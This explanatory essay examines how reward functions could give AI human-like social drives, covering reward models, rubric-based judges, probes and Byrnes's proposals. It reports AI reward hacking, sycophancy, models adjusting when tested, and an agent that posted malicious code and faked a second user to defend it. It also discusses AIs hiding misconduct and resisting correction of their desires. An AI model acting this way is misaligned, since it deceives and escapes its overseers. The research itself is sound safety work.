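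The ground truth, however, comes from people. The brain has no built-in labels for insults, but an engineer can pay people to supply them, because people already have the concept. A reward model also scores an AI's output, whereas Byrnes's predictors receive an animal's own thoughts. And a spider detector keeps correcting its predictor for life, while a reward model usually stays fixed as the AI trains against it. Marblestone argues in Asterisk that any brain-like AI that uses learned concepts for steering would need something like Byrnes's predictors. A reward model does part of that job, with human raters supplying the ground truth instead of the steering subsystem.

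If the more accurate answers in the training data were usually also more confident, the comparisons don't determine whether a reward model learns to reward accuracy or confidence. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Features as Rewards* that a flexible reward model can fit the same limited data in many ways. This makes it unreliable on new cases and open to reward hacking, where an AI gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

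More data would help separate accuracy from confidence, but it would not help when the raters are mistaken. They choose the answer that seems better to them, and a persuasive wrong answer can seem better than a correct but awkward one. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the AI safety organisation LawZero makes the related criticism that this kind of training explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on evaluators' preferences.

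Christiano gave a similar warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his concern that training gives an AI an incentive to get a high score instead of teaching it to help people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said AI systems can notice when they are being tested and are already adjusting to what they think the evaluator wants.

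His main example was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude model. The UK AI Security Institute had given the agent a challenge, and it posted malicious code on a public site to complete it. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable. This is good evidence that an AI may pursue a task in ways that people would object to, but it does not show that a reward model was responsible, since many other parts of training could produce the same behaviour.

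### Language models that judge against written criteria

A language model can now do much of the raters' work by checking an answer against written principles or a list of criteria, called a rubric. Anthropic described an early version in 2022, in which a language model compared answers according to written principles and a reward model learned from its choices. In many recent systems, the language model's assessments determine the reward directly.

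Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this works. Each criterion has a weight w, and the judge returns g = 1 if the answer meets it and g = 0 if it doesn't. When all the criteria describe desirable properties, the reward is

R = Σwg / Σw.

Suppose a rubric for a medical answer gives 5 points for telling a patient with chest pain to seek urgent help, 3 for naming two warning signs and 2 for avoiding jargon. If the judge decides that an answer meets the first and third criteria, the reward is 7/10, or 0.7. A rubric can also list undesirable properties and give credit for avoiding them.

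Using a language model as the judge removes much of the original grounding problem, at least for text. Engineers don't need to know where the judge's network stores the concept of respect, because the word "respect" in a criterion is enough to activate it. The genome never had a comparable way to pick out a learned concept. Byrnes argued against Silver and Sutton that a reward function has to be written in source code, not natural language. That argument is weaker now that a few lines of code can pass a sentence to a model that understands it. But he also predicted that with a learned component inside the reward function, systems would still game the reward, only in a different way, and recent experiments largely support him.

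Mahmoud and colleagues first checked how well several judges performed on ordinary answers. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models from different companies, on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions:

| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | Criteria wrongly credited, medical | Criteria wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
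| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

They then trained a small language model with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 percent on science questions, with no upward trend.

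These shares are not directly comparable with the error rates in the table, which cover all criteria, not just newly credited ones. Still, the rise under the weaker judge means that a growing share of the apparent progress consisted of the judge's mistakes. On a separate health benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end. Larger trained models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weaker judge in much the same way.

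The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36 percent of the mistakes, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as giving one warning sign when the rubric required two. In 35 percent, it credited something that was not in the answer. In the other 29 percent, it accepted a loosely related claim or the right general topic in place of the precise point.

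A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to apply the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Strong judges preferred the original model when asked for an overall assessment without a rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so adding claims could raise the score even when some were wrong.

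The strong judges can also be wrong. They matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. The experiments also used fairly small models and older judges, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the newest systems. The general pattern, that AI systems exploit rubric rewards in practice, is better supported. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from runs in which a training judge and a stronger judge graded the same answers. It proposes varying the rubric reward during training, which takes a one-line change and no extra calls to the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed in which researchers give a judge a known bias and study how a model learns to exploit it during training.

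In Patel's November 2026 interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano says he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to work for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

Even a judge with an accurate concept of flourishing may be unable to determine whether a piece of advice helped the person who followed it, because it only has the text. Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement applies here too. A measurement such as heart rate records a real consequence but contains no concept of health. An engineer could combine the two by giving the judge records of what happened after the advice was followed. This would make the reward harder to game with words alone, though an AI that could alter the records could still mislead the judge.

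### Rewards read from a network's internal activity

Measurements, reward models and judges usually score what an AI does or writes. A linear probe or similar small classifier can instead score what the network represents as the AI acts or writes. Such a classifier is the closest engineering counterpart to Byrnes's learned predictors. He calls the human reward function "non-behaviorist" because it depends on thoughts as well as outward behaviour.

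Prasad and colleagues, who work at the AI company Goodfire, used probes to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. They worked with Gemma 3, a model from Google with 12 billion parameters:

1. Gemma wrote long answers to factual questions. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web to label each claim as supported or false.
2. The researchers trained probes to find claims in Gemma's internal activity and estimate whether each was false.
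3. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
4. Further probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, estimated whether the withdrawal or correction was a good one. Their estimate, multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance, became the reward.

The full system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from successful withdrawals and corrections, and 35 came from inserting those edits into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Gemma made about as many factual claims as before, so it had not simply become more cautious, and its results on standard tests barely changed.

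Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Choosing among 256 possible corrections for each false claim with the probes also gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing with Gemma's own written ratings. Gemma's activity therefore contained information about the quality of a correction that was missing from its written ratings.

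Probes can also help with the cellar problem. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish between representing a concept and relying on it. For example, a program that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decisions on gender. Their method, also developed at Goodfire, measures how strongly a decision depends on an unwanted concept and penalises that dependence during training.

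In one test, researchers trained an image classifier on pictures of birds whose backgrounds always matched their type, so the labels were consistent with classifying by either the bird or the background. With a penalty for relying on the background, the classifier did about as well as possible even on its worst group of images. A similar penalty would train a spider predictor to ignore cellars. This method works only if someone already knows which concept to rule out.

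Fel and colleagues also applied the method to language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, without changing the preference data or reducing general ability. A related method, which used readings of an unwanted concept as part of the reward, suppressed reward hacking while the models still performed well on the task by honest means. The effect carried over to another task.

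Training a model on a probe's reading can make that reading less reliable. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The probes still worked at the end of training, though they warn that more training might change this. In the experiments of Fel and colleagues, the original probe sometimes became less accurate, but a new probe trained on the finished model could recover the concept in most cases. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector was accurate and the model stayed close to one that was already honest.

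A probe also needs labelled examples, so it still requires a source of ground truth. For factual claims, Gemini could look up the answers. A search can't settle whether a person is flourishing, and the probe would learn the errors in labels from people or judges. Byrnes's predictor for other people's feelings gets its labels from one's own bodily states, but a language model has no obvious equivalent.

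## Whether artificial systems could be given human-like social drives

Engineers could also build a different kind of AI, with internal states that play the role of hunger or a heartbeat. Byrnes studies social instincts mainly to prepare for such a system, which he calls brain-like AGI. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means AI that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects. A brain-like version would use learning methods similar to the brain's, building a world model from experience while a reward function shaped its goals.

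To give an artificial system human-like social drives, someone would have to write a reward function that produces them. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes uses AlphaZero to show how much depends on the reward function. If the program received −1 for winning and +1 for losing, it would become superhumanly good at losing. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends only a few paragraphs on choosing the reward and the rest on maximising it.

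### Choosing motives or choosing instincts

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two broad ways to give such a system good motives. With "controlled AGI", the designers decide what the system should want, such as to design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and try to produce exactly that motive. With "social-instinct AGI", they work out how the innate drives in the human steering subsystem give rise to compassion and moral intuitions, then install an edited version of those drives instead of choosing the goal themselves. Their confidence in the system's motives then rests on understanding the process that shaped them.

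Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) is a concrete version of the direct path. Engineers would let an AI learn about the world, find the pattern of activity that represents "human flourishing", and make that concept extremely desirable to the AI. But the pattern they find might instead represent a person saying the words "human flourishing". Byrnes is less worried that the AI would trick itself into believing that people are flourishing. He argues that someone who loves the moon would not respond to a threat against it by making himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling.

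By December 2025, when he wrote *My AGI safety research*, he thought both paths had severe problems that might have no solution. A directly installed motive seemed likely to clash with continued learning. His main worry about social instincts was that they might work only in agents that think at human speed, live among people and have roughly as much power as those around them. He still recommends research on both, partly because engineers could combine them.

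### What the builder would have to supply

Byrnes's fullest account is *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). It lists three technical ingredients, to which the builder would have to add suitable experience:

| What the system needs | How people get it, in Byrnes's account | Options for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of feelings that the reward function can read | Their own bodily states train a predictor | Give the AI emotion-like states, or find and label the concepts it learns by watching people |
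| Attention to people | Inborn detectors for faces, voices and touch trigger a reflex | Use ordinary trained classifiers, and add some reward for attending to people |
| Social rewards | Steering circuits respond to other people's apparent feelings | Write code modelled on those circuits |
| Experience | They grow up among other people | Show the AI videos, and let it talk to people the engineers have chosen |

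Engineers could also try to hand-code concepts of feelings, but Byrnes doubts that this makes sense. The hard part is connecting "distress" to faces, voices and situations, and the AI has to learn those connections. He leans towards finding and labelling concepts the AI has learned. A detailed model of human emotions would help with every option, but he doesn't know how to get one soon.

The detectors would influence whom the AI cares about. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria if they were too strict, or devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears if they were too loose. Byrnes would tune them to people rather than animals, and expects animals to do well because people want them to. This is a weak safeguard, since he adds that people mostly want it when it requires no sacrifice from them.

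Byrnes argues that raising an AI in a loving family, a popular suggestion, would not substitute for building the circuits behind social drives. He notes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with great affection, and that such stories often end in terrible injuries. He cites the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a child's response to kind parents depends on evolved machinery, which engineers would have to build into an AI deliberately.

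Byrnes thinks raising an AI with the right drives in a loving family would probably work but might be too slow. Computer chips switch roughly ten million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running operations in parallel, an AI could still think 1,000 times faster than a person and gain about 20 years of experience in a week. Two thousand hours of live conversation would take another twelve weeks, unless several copies talked to different people at once and then merged what they had learned. Developers who skipped the conversations would have a large advantage. Byrnes therefore suggests relying mostly on videos, which engineers can speed up and label.

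Childhood would matter less if the AI kept learning after release, because its drives and the real world would go on shaping it. But the AI might take irreversible actions early, or rewrite its own code to preserve the desires it grew up with.

### Why Byrnes would not copy every drive

Byrnes wants to leave out spite, rage, teenage rebellion and the lust for power. In his model of compassion, engineers could do much of this by keeping the friend-or-enemy variable positive. The AI could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. However, an AI that learned about other people's emotions from its own might fail to recognise spite if it had never felt any. He suggests that the AI might need a very low level of spite, or might need it only during training.

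Sympathy alone would also be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only to increase pleasure might keep everyone drugged, like the robot in Byrnes's criticism of LeCun. Byrnes would therefore add approval reward, which leads people to feel pride, respect others' preferences and care about norms. He argues that extremely weak sympathy does nothing and extremely strong sympathy overwhelms everything else, so some range in between should avoid both problems. But this doesn't follow, since sympathy might become dangerous as soon as it is strong enough to matter.

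Approval reward has its own risk, because a sufficiently powerful AI could get admiration by brainwashing people. Byrnes also considers whether people are honest only because they might get caught. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out, but a superintelligent system could devise lies that nobody would discover.

He answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. He dislikes being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, but he will openly disagree with people who will think less of him for it. He concludes that pride in one's virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions. His conclusion is plausible, but it rests on introspection by someone who has never had such power. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed sane and humble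 through 30 years of great power in Singapore, but Lee's power was not absolute.

The AI would also need to take pride in the right things. Byrnes compares two ways someone might become a proud wine connoisseur. His friends might admire connoisseurs, or he might love wine, come to admire others who know about it, and take pride in being like them. Byrnes fears that an AI that acquired its pride through other people's admiration would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He prefers to start with an inborn dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, which he thinks led to his own scruples about honesty. He doesn't yet know exactly how liking something turns into pride in it.

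His favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI and tells people what it finds. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives he can think of seem even worse.

### Correcting desires too much or too little

Even a carefully chosen reward function has mistakes that an AI can learn to exploit. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, from August 2025, considers whether engineers could prevent this by limiting how far reward changes the AI's desires. If the changes continue indefinitely, the desires come to match the reward function, including its mistakes. If the changes stop early, the AI keeps whatever desires it has at that point, which may depend on the order of its experiences or on chance.

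An AI could also protect its own desires by avoiding experiences that would change them, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug. Engineers would welcome this if the desires were good, but it would stop them from correcting bad ones.

Byrnes thinks human brains limit only some of the changes. He imagines an all-powerful being, Omega, who offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. An AI whose reward depends only on outward behaviour would learn that undetected offences are good when it got away with small ones in its laboratory and benefited from them. It might eventually try something much worse.

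The difference is that merely thinking about the aliens' suffering gives Byrnes a negative reward. In his account, the predictor that recognises other people learns only when someone is physically present. When nobody is there, it keeps working and doesn't unlearn what it knows.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he had overstated the role of such pauses. Pausing the changes can produce phobias and risk aversion, but not kindness. In the Omega case, it matters most that the reward responds to the belief that the aliens are happy or suffering.

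*Reward Function Design* (December 2025) collects Byrnes's ideas in what he calls a "starter pack". It contains no finished reward functions, only five distinctions that a designer should consider:

- whether the reward depends only on behaviour and the state of the world, or also on what the AI is thinking
- whether a failure comes from rewarding the wrong thing, or from a learned desire that departs from the reward
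- whether the AI cares only about how the world ends up, or also about what happens on the way
- whether reward itself extends to similar situations, as when the thought of an unseen spider is unpleasant, or only the AI's expectations do
- whether learning changes the AI's desires too much or too little

The distinction between outcomes and what happens on the way matters especially for human control. An AI that wanted only for people to end up in control could take power now and return it much later, while an AI that wanted people to remain in control throughout would reject that plan. Byrnes thinks pride can work like the second goal, because it makes people feel good or bad about what they are doing at the moment.

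### Training a model to treat "self" and "other" alike

The company AE Studio has tried a much simpler intervention on language models. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes how to make a model's internal activity more similar when it processes text about itself and text about others. The researchers used three templates to generate pairs of prompts. To illustrate the idea, one prompt might concern what the model wants and the other what Bob wants. They ran the model on both prompts and adjusted it to reduce

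L = D(A_self, A_other),

where A_self and A_other are the two patterns of activity and D measures how much they differ.

The researchers trained three models, each with five random seeds, in a total of about 65 minutes. To measure how often the models deceived, they tested every trained version on 250 examples, or 3,750 in all. The examples came from a text scenario adapted from earlier work on deception in language models. The researchers also measured the average squared difference between the two patterns across the hidden layers, to check whether the overlap had spread beyond the part of the network they trained.

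Like Byrnes's theory, the method uses the overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. But AE Studio's training adds nothing like the compassion circuit, which in his theory determines whether another person's distress feels bad. The deception test can't show whether a model cares about anyone, since a model might deceive less only because it has become worse at tracking who knows or wants what. A useful assistant needs to track differences between itself and the user, such as the user having a nut allergy when it does not.

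Byrnes's objection to empathy by default would apply here too. If later training rewarded the model for treating itself and others differently, the model could learn to separate them again. A stronger test would be to continue training the model on tasks that reward deception and check whether the effect lasts.

### Does human kindness prove that it can be done?

Turner and Pope think their account of human values gives reason for hope. If simple inborn rewards and learning are enough to make people care about each other, engineers might be able to produce a caring AI without finding the concept of care inside it. Byrnes similarly argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI should be able to as well, and that if people can't, the outlook is bad whatever engineers do.

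This is a good argument that a reward function need not contain the concept of kindness, but a weaker one that engineers will find such a function, because evolution had many tries. Turner grants this but points out that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. Planning helps most when engineers understand how a drive leads to a value, which they mostly do not. Evolution could also continue after failures, since a lineage with disastrous drives could die out without taking everyone else with it. And natural selection favoured leaving offspring rather than being kind, so its record doesn't show how often an attempt to produce kindness succeeds.

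Byrnes expects that engineers would have to set the strength of some drives by trial and error, since people at either extreme of almost any drive have serious psychological problems. But tests could mislead the engineers, because an AI might learn to feel compassion for the other AIs in its test environment and remain indifferent to humans.

People also vary greatly in character. Byrnes contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who seems to have been brilliant and good, with the physicist William Shockley, whom he considers brilliant and awful. A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* added that almost nobody objected to slavery before the 18th century, even among those who saw slaves suffer every day, and credited culture and reasoning with much of the later change. If so, copying the inborn drives alone would leave out much of what makes modern people humane.

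Engineers could try to copy only the kindest people, but they don't know which inborn settings produce such people. Byrnes plans to look for clues in research on personality. He expects researchers to understand only part of the circuitry, and even a good copy would differ from any human in its upbringing, speed and perhaps size. The argument from human success applies most directly to an AI that is human-like in every respect, which nobody is likely to build. Competition would also create pressure to replace generous systems with ruthless ones.

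### When an AI's concepts stop resembling ours

An ontology is the set of concepts a mind uses to divide up the world, and an ontology shift is a major change in that set. Suppose engineers use examples to teach an AI to value people, and everyone in the examples has one body and one continuous life. The AI later invents a way to copy minds, pause the copies and merge them. The examples don't determine whether deleting a paused copy counts as killing someone. The AI might stop using the concept "person" and think in terms of computations instead. If its desire stayed attached to the old concept and the new concepts started with no value, it could become indifferent to people without any error in its reward.

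Byrnes says that a human facing a strange new case would consider it from several angles and notice how each one felt. An AI with a directly installed motive would have no such inborn reactions to consult. He thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". When they ask whether some future counts as flourishing, they draw on all their moral feelings, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases.

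Turner and Pope can reply that students still love their families after learning physics. As with dogs and cells, people keep using the familiar descriptions, which shows that a new scientific picture need not destroy a value. But Byrnes quotes the writer Wei Dai, who observed that even people who lose faith in God keep their other main concepts of themselves, other people and ordinary matter. A physics student also still has the same parents and the same inborn reactions, whereas an AI might find the old concepts useless for planning.

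The reply therefore supports giving a system social instincts more than it supports installing a motive directly, but those instincts could still fail. A detector for faces and voices would not respond to a paused copy of a mind, and a predictor trained on living people might not either.

In 2026 Byrnes described a dilemma. If engineers keep correcting the AI's reactions with new labels, new technology will eventually create cases where the labels no longer reflect what the engineers intended. If they stop, the AI's concepts will change and the old corrections will lose their meaning. He leans towards continuing to correct, which is what happens in people, and hopes to postpone some of the problems by having the AI advise people before it deploys new technology.

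A reader of his posts proposed avoiding the problem by making AIs averse to risk, an idea from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. The AI's utility would be

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the amount of whatever it values and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. Because each additional unit matters less, a small guaranteed payment could be more attractive than a gamble on taking over the world. In one example, the payment needed for cooperation falls from 2 percent of the universe to $1.99. Engineers would not have to know what the AI values or how it represents people.

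Byrnes objected that the AI might still have no reason to give honest advice about stopping a dangerous rival. Suppose rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, and failure or rejected advice leads to disaster. Honest advice is then worse for the AI than rebellion unless people are more than 50 percent likely to follow it. The reader replied that companies could train every AI to avoid risk, so no dangerous rival would appear. That would require very wide adoption and would make AIs cooperative rather than kind.

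### If advanced AI continues to build on language models

Byrnes works on brain-like AI because he guesses that language models will stop improving before they become AGI by his definition. He admitted in December 2025 that they hadn't yet stopped improving, and their rapid progress since then makes the guess less convincing. *My research agenda and work* argues that language models with added systems for continuous learning and planning are the most likely route to an AI capable of taking over, though it accepts that brain-like AI could still overtake them.

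In his work on reward design, he argues that rewarding outward behaviour will eventually teach an AI to hide its misconduct, because punishing lies in practice means punishing the lies that people detect. He expects this to apply equally to language models if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than from predicting text. A reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* noted that reinforcement learning already plays a growing role in language models and raises many of the same questions.

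The case for copying human drives is weaker for language models, which learn much about morality from text. The reader who raised slavery pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus can already use intuitions from its training to reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection, noting that strange futures are not really new to a language model because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. An ancient Egyptian could not have prepared for the modern world in that way. But Byrnes expects future technology to produce cases that no existing text covers.

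Engineers could still try one part of his proposal on language models. They could train a probe to detect when a model believes that a user is distressed, and make the probe's output part of the reward. People would have to label the probe's training data, and the model might learn to believe that users are happy instead of learning to help them.
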